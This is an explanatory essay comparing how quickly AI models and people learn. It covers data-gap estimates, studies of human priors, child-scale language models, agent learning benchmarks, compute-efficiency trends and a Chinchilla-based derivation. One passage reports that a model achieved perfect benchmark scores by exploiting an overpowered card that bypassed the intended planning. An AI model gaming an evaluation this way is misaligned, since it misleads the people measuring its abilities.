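Patel replies that evolution had nowhere to store the results. He puts the human genome at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 per cent codes for proteins, while a leading model's parameters fill terabytes. His genome figure is generous to the other side, because the genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, and storing them at two bits per letter takes only about 0.75 gigabytes. Patel thinks that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, the measures of error that a learner tries to reduce. The equivalent of training the parameters would still have to happen within a lifetime.

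This is evidence against the idea that people are born with something like a trained language model. Evolution could still have contributed a lot, because a few well-chosen assumptions take up hardly any space and can save a learner a lot of data. Frank mentions the theory that infants are born with "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events, which could plausibly fit in a genome.

Even so, evolution may explain much of the gap without making it any smaller. If people learn quickly because evolution gave them the right assumptions, an AI without those assumptions will keep learning slowly until somebody finds a way to supply them. The objection is stronger against forecasts that apply the full gap to every new skill. If most of a model's training text goes towards catching up with evolution, developers need to supply that text only once, and the model should learn much faster afterwards.

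### What people already know

People also bring knowledge from their own lives to a new task. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this helps by redrawing a video game to hide its familiar cues.

The researchers began with a small game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. Forty people who had received no instructions finished it in about 3,000 actions. When the researchers changed the graphics so that nothing looked like a ladder or a princess, another forty people needed about 6,500. A reinforcement learning agent took about 4 million actions for either version, because it had no prior knowledge of ladders. The agent therefore needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people in the original game, and about 600 times as many when the cues were hidden.

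The researchers then tested people on a larger game, with 120 new players for each version. The original took 1.8 minutes on average. Players took 4.3 minutes when plain blocks replaced the meaningful objects, and 6.1 when the pictures misled them, for example by showing dangerous things as coins and ice cream. General assumptions mattered more than specific ones. The average rose to 7.7 minutes when decoy blocks scattered everywhere hid which spots were worth exploring, and to 7.6 when surfaces that worked in the same way no longer looked alike.

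With all these cues hidden at once, people took about 20 minutes and died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 deaths in the original game. They moved almost randomly, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game.

This result shows that prior knowledge matters a lot, and defenders of the view that most of the gap disappears cite it. But people slowed down only elevenfold, while the gap in the small game was over a thousandfold. With the same slowdown there, people would still have learned about 120 times faster than the agent. The elevenfold figure may understate the role of prior knowledge, because the players still knew that things fall and that the left key moves the character left. Many also gave up before the end, so the slowest players may be missing from the average. On the other hand, the agent dates from 2018 and was too weak to attempt the larger game.

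Newer systems that learn from scratch do much better. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program that learns an internal model of each game and plans with it, beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play. It did best in fast games where points come often. In *Private Eye*, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring, it got about 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for the human. The gap varies this widely between games probably largely because humans have prior knowledge of how the world works.

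### Sight, sound and touch

Counting only words leaves out nearly everything a child experiences. A toddler who learns the word "cup" has already seen, held and dropped cups, while a model that reads only text has to work out what a cup is from the sentences around the word. Patel estimates that a person takes in tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood if all the senses are counted. Models train on 10 to 200 trillion tokens, so this estimate narrows the gap to roughly 100 to 20,000 times.

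The gap even reverses if one counts bits. The eyes together send the brain roughly 12 million bits of distinct information a second, and a child has been awake for about 200 million seconds by age twelve, which makes about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A training text of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this measure, the twelve-year-old has received about fifteen times as much data as the model.

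Sensory data probably teaches people less than the same amount of text would, since one second of looking at a wall is much like the next. Patel argues that people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else, even though they miss much of this data. Blindness is the better test because most sensory data is visual. If the quantity of data made people intelligent, losing most of it should reduce their intelligence far more than it does.

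He also says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million words. This is less convincing, because he gives no figure and a deaf child in a signing family may see about as much language as a hearing child hears. Blind and deaf people also still have touch, movement and the company of others, so their example doesn't show that a learner could do without the physical world.

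The quality of experience may matter more than the amount. Researchers quoted by Lancaster University emphasise that children choose much of their own experience. They crawl towards new toys, put them in their mouths and point at things until somebody names them. A model in pretraining does not choose which sentence it trains on next. If this difference explains much of the gap, adding millions of hours of video to a model's training would help less than one would expect from the bit counts.

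### Learning in context

A trained model is arguably a better match for an adult than an untrained one, since adults and trained models both bring a lot of knowledge to a new task. The fair comparison would then be how quickly each learns something new, which a model often does in context. A leading model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. The near-human results on Ou's board-game benchmark also support this view.

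Patel answers that even after pretraining, a model needs a lot of expert teaching for each new skill. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model trained with reinforcement learning attempts each problem hundreds or thousands of times. The model therefore makes at least several hundred times as many attempts per problem, and it also works through far more problems.

Patel and the people who point to in-context learning are describing different kinds of learning. What a model learns in context lasts only for the session unless someone saves it in notes or trains the model on it, whereas developers use expert examples to give the model a lasting and dependable skill. A new employee can pick something up on the job and still know it months later. The gap may already be close to zero for a task that fits within one session, but Patel's figure is probably the better guide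 for a job that takes a person a year to learn.

Frank notes that in-context learning seems to appear only after training on very large amounts of text, and that language models trained on human-sized amounts show none. A child acquires both language and the ability to learn in context from a few million words.

### Children and models with the same data

The most direct way to compare learners is to give them the same data. In the BabyLM Challenge, teams compete to train the best language model with training data limited to 10 million or 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), which drew on more than 30 entries, reports that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, while large models typically use roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as many.

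Two studies from 2026 suggest that the gap between AI and human learning depends on which part of language one tests. *Baby Scale* describes small models trained on recordings of individual families. Their grammar kept improving with more data, even at this scale, but their grasp of meaning and knowledge of the world improved much less. That fits the idea that children learn about the world mainly by living in it. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* compares GPT-2 with count models, which tally which words follow which, and identifies conditions in which the count models do as well or better. With so little text, a modern neural network may have hardly any advantage over much cruder methods.

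Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, asked whether the gap stays the same as a child grows. He used checklists on which parents had repeatedly marked the words their children said, covering 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. His model treats each word as a bucket that fills with drops of experience. The odds that a child says a given word grow with age t in proportion to

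t^κ

where κ (kappa) measures acceleration. If κ is 1, every drop is the same size, and the odds double when the child's age doubles. If κ is greater than 1, later drops are bigger.

Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at 10.6, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

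He then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard, and found values of κ around 1. Each doubling of the data removed about the same share of a model's remaining error, whereas for children the share grew.

If Frank is right, no single ratio describes the gap even for one skill, because a four-year-old is further ahead of the model than a two-year-old is. The slow-learner argument treats the human rate as fixed at 1, which is too simple for early childhood. Frank's findings call for caution, though, because they come from fitting curves and not from an experiment, and because the parents reported what their children said, so the figures also reflect growing control of the mouth and voice. He also suggests that children speed up partly because they use words they know to work out new ones. A large modern model can do something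 similar in context, but small GPT-2 models are a poor test of that ability.

### Choosing a starting point

The right measure of the gap depends on what is being forecast. Patel's count of words is the right starting point for forecasting when developers could train a capable model on no more text than a person encounters. It is a poor starting point for forecasts about office work, because developers have already done the pretraining and what matters is how much more training each new skill takes. The gap in computation is the one to use for forecasting how far AI software could improve on a fixed stock of chips.

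The doubling time has to measure the same thing as the gap. The three-month doubling time from *EdgeBench* is for finished agents at work, so it is little help in predicting how soon models will need a million times less text. People can get almost any date for AI catching up with humans by combining the most alarming trend with the most reassuring gap, or the reverse.

The table lists the main estimates of the gap and the number of doublings needed to close it under each. Several figures come from the calculations above, and most are uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

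| Comparison | Gap | Doublings | Forecast it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words met by adulthood and a model's training text (Patel) | 50,000 to 1,000,000 | 16 to 20 | When a model could learn language and general knowledge from a human-sized amount of text |
| All the senses, counted in tokens (Patel) | 100 to 20,000 | 7 to 14 | When a robot could learn about the physical world from a childhood's worth of experience |
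| StarCraft practice (from Vinyals and colleagues) | 50 to 12,000 | 6 to 14 | When AI could learn a complex skill by trial and error without a cheap simulator |
| A small game without familiar cues (Dubey and colleagues) | 600 | 9 | When AI could cope with surroundings unlike anything in its training |
| Attempts at each practice problem (Patel) | Hundreds to thousands | 7 to 12 | When AI could learn a new profession without a large supply of expert examples |
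| Computation for a projected human-level model (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 100,000 | 17 | How much more cheaply developers could train a human-level model |
| Computation for the first fully automated AI researchers (*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*) | 100 to 1,000,000, centred on 10,000 | 7 to 20, centred on 13 | How far AI could improve its own software before it matched human learning |
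| Ten games of a new board game (Ou) | Close to 1 | About 0 | When AI could learn short tasks within a single session |

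## Measuring how fast AI learning is improving

Nobody has tracked AI's learning rate against the human rate over many years. Researchers have measured how quickly AI agents improve while they work on a task, but only for models released since 2025. They have also measured how much computation it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance, and those records go back to 2012.

### Improvement during a task

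The three-month doubling time comes from *EdgeBench*, which researchers at the Chinese technology company ByteDance published in July 2026. It contains 134 tasks in science, software engineering, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. Each task allows at least twelve hours of work. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours on the tasks for which the researchers recorded their time.

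The agent can run programs and tests any number of times in a private workspace. It chooses when to submit its work to a separate judge, which checks it against hidden cases and returns a score or a list of errors. In one task, an agent running GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over twelve hours, but only 27 of its 224 submissions improved that score noticeably.

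Single runs are jagged like this one, but the average over all the tasks is smooth. The researchers collected about 38,000 hours of agents' work and fitted a log-sigmoid, a curve that is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale, to each model's average score. It explained at least 99.7 per cent of the variation for every model. When they fitted the curve to only the first six and a half hours, it predicted scores for the rest of the twelve hours to within about a point.

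They explain the shape by supposing that each solved part of a task helps to unlock other parts. If x is the share of the reachable score that the agent has already earned, then

dx / d(log t) = β x (1 − x)

where t is working time and β sets the pace. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow near the end because little is left to unlock. The equation uses the logarithm of time because harder steps open up many times more possibilities to search. Near the middle of the curve, each doubling of working time therefore adds about the same number of points. An agent that gained five points between its first and second hours would need until the fourth hour to gain another five.

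Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, so the close fit is less impressive than it sounds. The fit also describes how a single model improves over a period of hours, whereas the claim that newer models learn faster is based on a much smaller comparison.

For that comparison, the researchers picked 18 tasks on which the models made similar first attempts, scoring about 7 points out of 100. This limits the advantage of models that already know more. They defined learning speed as the average number of points an agent gains in two hours, and fitted a line through the two best models at each release date. A larger share of newer models' submissions beat their previous best, so their improvement did not come only from submitting more often.

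*EdgeBench* compared models released between September 2025 and May 2026. At one doubling every three months, that period contains fewer than three doublings. In the slow-learner argument, closing a hundredfold gap takes seven doublings, and closing a millionfold gap takes twenty. The period also begins when agents had only just become able to work alone for hours, and even a modest score can be a large multiple of a low starting one. A rise from 4 points to 32, for example, would count as eightfold.

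Points are a questionable unit of learning, because an improvement that is modest in points can be large when measured by time. On the full set of tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 36.8 after two hours, 24 per cent more than the 29.7 scored by GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released seven weeks earlier. But GPT-5.4 took six hours to reach 36.5, so GPT-5.5 reached that level about three times as fast. These totals include what each model knew at the start, so they don't isolate learning. The time needed to reach a given score is closer to what the slow-learner argument requires, but the three-month figure is based on points.

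Some of the measured gain may come from luck rather than better learning, since an agent that keeps trying will sometimes improve its best score by chance. To test this, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour runs with no memory of one another. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, compared with 36.1 for the best of the six separate runs. Carrying experience through all twelve hours clearly helped, but the best of the separate runs still achieved most of the continuous run's score.

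The same model scored 5.8 points higher after two hours when its context could hold a million tokens instead of 200,000. Developers can therefore make a model learn faster by letting it keep more of its work in context, without changing how well it draws lessons from that work.

*EdgeBench* has no human learning curve, which is its most serious limitation for the slow-learner argument. The researchers recorded how long experts worked but not how their scores rose during that time, so nobody can tell from these results whether GPT-5.5 learned the tasks at a tenth of the human rate or at ten times that rate.

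### Improvement compared with people

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), published six days before ByteDance's results, reported almost the opposite about two of the same models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 played *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based game, up to 30 times in a row. They had the rulebook, could take notes, and were told that only the last fifth of their games would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an expert could reach.

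Newer models scored higher than those of a year earlier, but only because they played better from the first game. Their ability to learn from practice had not visibly improved.

The details suggest why. Careless play causes "fatigue", which uses up the player's cards. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, and a player who moves at random takes 3.5. Both models took 2.1 and didn't improve with practice. They also stuck to a few types of deck, although the choice of deck can double the achievable score. When Epoch AI gave models advice from an experienced player, the models achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. So they were poor at using lessons as well as finding them, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

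Epoch AI's benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, describes a later comparison with humans. Fifteen people, paid $30 an hour, learned the game through a text interface, and two dropped out early. Like the models, they could play ten games, of which the last two counted. The best player reached all 21 objectives.

Epoch AI measures a model's learning by subtracting its better score in a separate two-game run from its better score in the last two games of a ten-game run. For people, it subtracts the better score of their first two games from the better score of their last two. This may overstate human learning, because people knew their first games didn't count, but their transcripts showed no sign that anyone didn't try in those games. On this measure, the models of July 2026 showed no detectable learning, and some did worse after practice.

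In October 2026, Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* reported a misleading result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had also used the card, but Epoch AI banned it because it let players bypass much of the planning that the benchmark was supposed to test.

The evidence of learning became stronger that autumn. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. By early December, Ou had identified Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games, almost as much as people do.

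Fitting a doubling time to this sequence makes no sense, because models went from no measurable learning to nearly human learning in about five months, and doubling zero still gives zero. One plausible explanation is that practice only began to help once models could write notes worth rereading. Epoch AI has observed that more capable models take better notes and gain more from practice.

The test may also have understated how well earlier agents could learn. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark in July, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. It thought agents would show more learning with a better setup. Epoch AI accepted the general point but declined to make the agents reorganise their notes, because it regards keeping good notes as part of the skill being tested.

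The two benchmarks probably disagreed in July because they give agents different help. In *EdgeBench*, the agent keeps its files and gets a verdict on each submission. In the board game, it has to work out which of its many decisions made it miss objectives, then record the lesson in its notes for the next game. Much professional work is like the board game. A manager who makes a bad hire may not find out for a year, and may have no one to explain which interview question would have prevented it.

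A third test, ARC-AGI-3, compares models with people more directly. It is a collection of small turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Its developer, ARC Prize, tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who completed each level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. For this one kind of learning, the model has reached rate parity with people, measured in experience. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after AI could solve the puzzles.

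The result depends on how much the model can keep of its earlier reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6 per cent when OpenAI's software preserved its reasoning from one move to the next, but 62.7 per cent when it could keep only the notes it chose to write. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which makes them easier to learn from than most real-life situations.

### The computation needed for training

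In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much computation it took to train a network to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less than in 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

Later estimates are higher. Ho and colleagues found a threefold yearly gain in the pretraining of language models up to 2023, which means that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every seven and a half months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) placed models and tests on a common scale to allow comparisons between models that had never taken the same tests. It estimates a gain of about sixfold a year, or a halving every 4.6 months.

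MIRI puts the gain between 2023 and 2025 far higher, at 16- to 60-fold a year, which would halve the computation required every two to three months. The estimate comes from a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation so far. It therefore measures "catch-up" progress, meaning how little computation developers need to repeat something that has already been done. Later developers have advantages that the first one lacked, such as the chance to train on a stronger model's answers. One participant in the discussion of MIRI's estimate found it reasonable for the fall in computation needed to reach benchmark scores, but too high as a measure of progress in algorithms.

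These four figures do not by themselves show a steady acceleration, because some of the increase must come from changes in what the researchers measured. The first figure concerns images and the second pretraining, while the last covers followers and includes training after pretraining.

AI companies know more about their own models than outsiders do. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. He reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates of their computation have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate the computation behind recent models in particular, they will underestimate how fast efficiency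 is improving.

Companies have also begun to publish their models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined OpenAI's figures for the independent evaluator METR. The figures cover 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5 in 2022, tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

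Something important may have changed at OpenAI in early 2026, but its models didn't necessarily begin to learn seven times faster. Loss also falls when a company uses more computation or trains on more text, and because the test text is all computer code, a greater emphasis on code in training would lower it too. The steep part of the line covers less than a year. As Kaplan notes, pretraining loss also doesn't measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

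A company can separate the gains from better algorithms from the gains from more computation if it knows how its old methods perform at different scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows how this probably works with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. It calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient.

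Part of that gain depends on the extra computation, because many improvements work better in larger training runs. To remove this effect, the company would test its 2026 methods with only the 10²⁵ operations it used in 2025. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that result, the gain is 2.5-fold. This lower figure is the right one for forecasting how AI would improve on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson expects the two figures to differ little in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and computation doesn't grow much between measurements. He suspects rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from the first method.

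### Better learning or better data

These estimates generally count any improvement that extra computation doesn't explain as "algorithmic", including gains from better training data. A developer who throws out spam and adds good textbooks can reach the same performance with less computation, even though the model learns the same way as before.

Whether the gain comes from data matters a great deal for the slow-learner argument, because a developer can clean up web data once for every future model but can't clean up in advance what an AI will encounter in an unfamiliar job. If most of the gain comes from data, as Patel believes, AI may get much better at everything people have written about but hardly any better at learning things they haven't.

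The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, drawing largely on a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, highlights two changes that made the core learning method more efficient. In 2017 and 2018, developers replaced an older kind of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over the older network grows with scale. In 2022, developers corrected a mistake in how they divided computation between model size and the amount of training text.

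Fogelson, one of the paper's co-authors, rejects some readers' conclusion that better data must explain whatever improvement these changes don't. The paper measures progress by loss and isn't meant to explain why models got better at useful tasks. A model can improve a lot at mathematics, for example, with little change in how well it predicts ordinary text.

Another forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, argues for the importance of algorithms, using evidence from models whose developers publish their methods. It lists many recent changes, including networks with hundreds of specialised parts that use only a few for each token, more efficient ways of storing context, and a more stable method of adjusting the parameters. It estimates that together these changes reduce computation more than tenfold, without using a stronger model's answers or machine-written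 text. Yet the list also includes using a language model to rephrase training material, which is an improvement in the data. Developers usually change algorithms and data at the same time, and outsiders see only the combined result.

A fairly simple experiment would separate the gains due to better methods from those due to better data. Suppose that reaching some level takes 1,000 units of computation with old methods and old data, and 100 with new methods and new data. Researchers would then test the new methods on the old data and the old methods on the new data. If the first combination needed 500 units and the second needed 200, the methods would account for a twofold gain and the data for a fivefold one. Only the twofold gain would be evidence of better learning. To measure a gain in sample efficiency, researchers would have to count examples instead of operations. The large companies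 could run this experiment on recent models, but outsiders mostly can't, because they lack the old training data and the money.

### Reinforcement learning

There is even less evidence that reinforcement learning has become more sample-efficient. In *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, O'Neill says training currently needs about a thousand attempts per task to teach a model one skill. There is no comparable figure for earlier years, so nobody can calculate a trend from it.

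Game-playing programs such as EfficientZero V2 have improved, but they rely on an internal model of each game, and language models still lack an equivalent for open-ended tasks.

A fall in the number of attempts wouldn't prove that the reinforcement learning method had improved either, because better pretraining can have the same effect. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries needs about a thousand attempts to produce its first success for training to reinforce. If better pretraining raises its success rate to one in ten, it needs about ten. Training then looks a hundred times more efficient, even though the reinforcement learning method is the same. A fair test would start the old and new methods from the same pretrained model and count the attempts each needs to reach the same score.

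Reinforcement learning extracts very little information from each attempt, as sceptics sometimes point out, because hours of work may be graded only as right or wrong. This explains why it is inefficient but is little evidence of how fast it is improving. A method that always needs 10,000 times as much computation as pretraining can improve at the same pace as pretraining.

### Matching a trend to a gap

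The most common mistake in forecasts of this kind is to take the gap from one measure of learning and the doubling time from another. For example, combining Patel's millionfold gap in words with the three-month doubling time from *EdgeBench* would put rate parity five years away, at the end of 2031.

The forecast is meaningless because it combines measures of two different things. The gap is based on how much text a model needs in pretraining, while the doubling time is based on how many points a finished agent gains in two hours. The two measures can even move in opposite directions. Suppose a company triples its training text from 10 trillion to 30 trillion tokens, and the new model learns eight times as fast on the job. The gap would grow from 50,000-fold to 150,000-fold by Patel's count but shrink eightfold by the other measure.

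OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 2020, and leading models now train on roughly 30 to 670 times as many. The ratio of words a model trains on to words a person learns from has been growing for six years, and over that time models got better at nearly everything, including learning from their context.

OpenAI found in 2020 that the computation needed to recognise images was halving every 16 months. Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse by applying this trend to the millionfold gap, which would then take a reassuring 27 years to close. Like the other trend, this one has little to do with words.

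A comparison can mislead even when it seems to measure the same thing throughout. The agent that Dubey and colleagues tested in 2018 needed about 600 times as many actions as people in a game without familiar cues, while GPT-6 Astra now needs about half as many as people in unfamiliar puzzles. Together, the two results suggest that AI's learning efficiency relative to people has doubled about every nine months. But the 2018 agent began with no knowledge, while GPT-6 Astra had been through pretraining, so most of that progress may come from what it already knew.

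O'Neill accepts that the millionfold gap is real but objects that "it's measuring the wrong loop", because pretraining only produces the model, which can then learn in other ways. That is a good reason not to use Patel's gap to forecast learning on the job, but the gap there could still be large, and researchers need to measure it separately for each kind of work.

The gap in computation is the only large gap with a suitable trend. Forethought's estimated 10,000-fold gap would take 8.4 years to close if compute efficiency improved threefold a year, and 5.1 years if it improved sixfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse's 100,000-fold gap would take 10.5 or 6.4 years. Both estimates are for AI systems that were hypothetical at the time, so these periods begin when such a system exists. The calculation also assumes that compute efficiency keeps improving at the same rate.

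Based on Kaplan's figures, the starting gap could be much smaller. For a human-level model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the gap would be only a hundredfold, and a sixfold improvement each year would close it in 2.6 years. The model would then need about as much computation to learn as a person does, but it might still need far more examples, since much of the sixfold gain may come from better data.

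No suitable data series shows how the gap is changing between the number of words AI models need to learn and the number humans need. Such a series would track how many words successive models need to reach a fixed level of skill. The BabyLM Challenge comes closest because it holds the amount of text constant while the methods change, but it tests small models, so its results may not carry over to large ones.

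| Gap | Trend that fits it | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, 10,000-fold | Compute efficiency, improving three- to sixfold a year | 5 to 8 years from the first fully automated AI researchers |
| Computation, 100,000-fold | Compute efficiency, improving three- to sixfold a year | 6 to 10 years from the first human-level model of that size |
| Actions needed in unfamiliar puzzle games | Results on ARC-AGI-3 | Already closed by GPT-6 Astra |
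| Improvement over ten games of a new board game | Learning scores from Epoch AI | Nearly closed |
| Learning during day-long professional tasks | Learning speed in *EdgeBench*, doubling every three months | Unknown, because nobody has measured how fast people learn the same tasks |
| Words needed to learn language and general knowledge | Words needed to reach a fixed level of skill | Unknown, because there is no long series for large models |
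| Attempts needed at each practice problem | Attempts needed from the same pretrained model | Unknown, because there is no public series |

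## What could multiply the learning rate, and by how much

A trend is easier to trust when we know what drives it and how much further those drivers can push it. Developers can get a model to learn more from each example by making it larger or training it better. They can also run many copies that pool their experience, so the whole system learns more in a day even if each copy learns no faster.

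### Larger models

Larger models need less data to reach the same performance. But in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel rejects the idea that models as large as the brain might learn as efficiently as people, because a standard formula implies that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel estimates that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, models would have to be twenty times larger to match the brain's size.

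The formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced a language model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can predict every next word. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. The researchers estimated A, B, a and b from more than 400 training runs. Since the formula adds the two kinds of extra loss, a larger model can remove only the part that comes from limited size.

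Patel gives only the result, but the derivation is short. Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of computation. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a model with 1 per cent more parameters has to make do with about 1 per cent fewer tokens. The loss is lowest when the benefit of the extra parameters exactly cancels the harm from the missing tokens, which happens when

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

Researchers call such a model compute-optimal. Its loss from limited size is b/a times its loss from limited data, so together they come to

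(1 + b/a) × B/D^b

Now let the number of parameters grow without limit, so that the loss from limited size disappears. The model can then reach the same total loss with a smaller number of tokens, D′, where

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

Rearranging gives the saving in data:

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the published values, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, a model of unlimited size would need about 8.5 times less data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Its corrected values, 0.3478 and 0.3658, lower that figure to about 7.1. Either way, unlimited size gives only about three doublings of sample efficiency, so a millionfold gap would still be more than 100,000-fold. By the same formula, a model twenty times larger, about the size of a brain, would need only about 4.5 times less data.

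This result holds only for a model that is already compute-optimal, with about 20 training tokens for each parameter. By Patel's figures, leading models are near that ratio. But developers often train smaller models on far more text, because small models are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) mentions ratios of 2,000 tokens per parameter. For a model trained at that ratio, the formula gives about a 200-fold saving in data. Most of that saving comes from making the model larger, since a compute-optimal model would already need about 24 times less data to reach the same loss.

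Applying the Chinchilla formula to an infinitely large model is also the most extreme extrapolation possible. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original training runs well but becomes less accurate as runs grow larger than those used to fit it. When data is scarce, adding parameters can even make models worse. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that this often happened past a certain size in models trained on 10 to 100 million words. It proposes running text through the same layers repeatedly, which uses more computation without adding parameters.

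Some readers of Patel's essay objected that pretraining loss is the wrong measure. One pointed out that a small fall in loss might carry a model past a threshold beyond which it learns far better from context or from reinforcement learning. Another noted that people would do much worse than language models at predicting the next word, so the amount of data a model needs to reach a particular loss is a poor basis for comparing it with people. Both points seem right. The derivation is good evidence that size alone won't let a model pretrain on as little text as a person encounters, but it doesn't rule out that a larger model would learn new skills quickly after pretraining.

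### Better training from scratch

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson expects AI to match or exceed human sample efficiency through some combination of better training from scratch, in-context learning, synthetic data and entirely new methods. He is unsure whether better training from scratch would be enough alone.

Kim and colleagues tested how good a model could become with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of web text, which is also Patel's estimate of how much a person takes in before adulthood. With ordinary methods, the model began to memorise the text if they repeated it too often or added too many parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

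They strengthened weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising, to as much as thirty times its usual level. With this change, larger models kept getting better. They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. This probably works because a single model tends to learn one of several useful patterns in the data, and separately trained models learn different ones.

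Kim and colleagues estimated, by extrapolating to unlimited parameters and unlimited models, that these methods need 5.17 times less data than ordinary ones. Running many models would take a lot of compute, but they compressed eight into one and kept 83 per cent of the benefit. The gain was larger when they trained an existing model further on mathematics, where 4 billion tokens with the new methods did better than 73 billion with the old. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that a group of models trained on 100 million tokens matched an ordinary model trained on a billion.

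These results are better evidence of improved learning than most trends in compute efficiency, because the data stayed the same and only the method changed. But the gains are still small compared with the gap between AI and human learning. Kim and colleagues' best method, trained on about as much text as a person encounters, does about as well as an ordinary method trained on a billion tokens, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion.

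### Practice that the AI makes for itself

An AI can also learn more from a small amount of real experience by generating extra practice from it. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced the clearest success, EfficientZero, which later led to EfficientZero V2.

EfficientZero plays a small amount of a real game and learns to predict what each possible action will lead to. Before each move, it uses these predictions to search through imagined continuations and picks the action that looks best. It then trains itself to prefer the actions that did best in the search, so its next search starts from better guesses. It also goes back over its old games with its improved predictions to learn more from them.

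After two hours of play per game, EfficientZero's median score across 26 Atari games was 16 per cent above the human score. DQN, a DeepMind program from 2015, had a median 4 per cent below the human score after 500 times as much play, although its average was somewhat higher than EfficientZero's. A 500-fold gain is nine doublings, far more than any measured gain in pretraining. But EfficientZero beat the human score in only 14 of the 26 games.

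*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a more ambitious example, Dreamer 4, which learned to simulate the video game *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then learned to find diamonds, a task that takes thousands of steps, by practising only inside this simulation. It did much better than earlier systems that used a hundred times as much data.

This method takes a lot of computation, since every hour of real experience needs many hours of imagined practice. *Dissolving* argues that most of the remaining ways to improve sample efficiency also use more computation to learn from less data. Compute efficiency could then stay flat or fall while sample efficiency rises. That would matter little to a company that has spare chips and lacks only data, but a great deal to one that is short of both.

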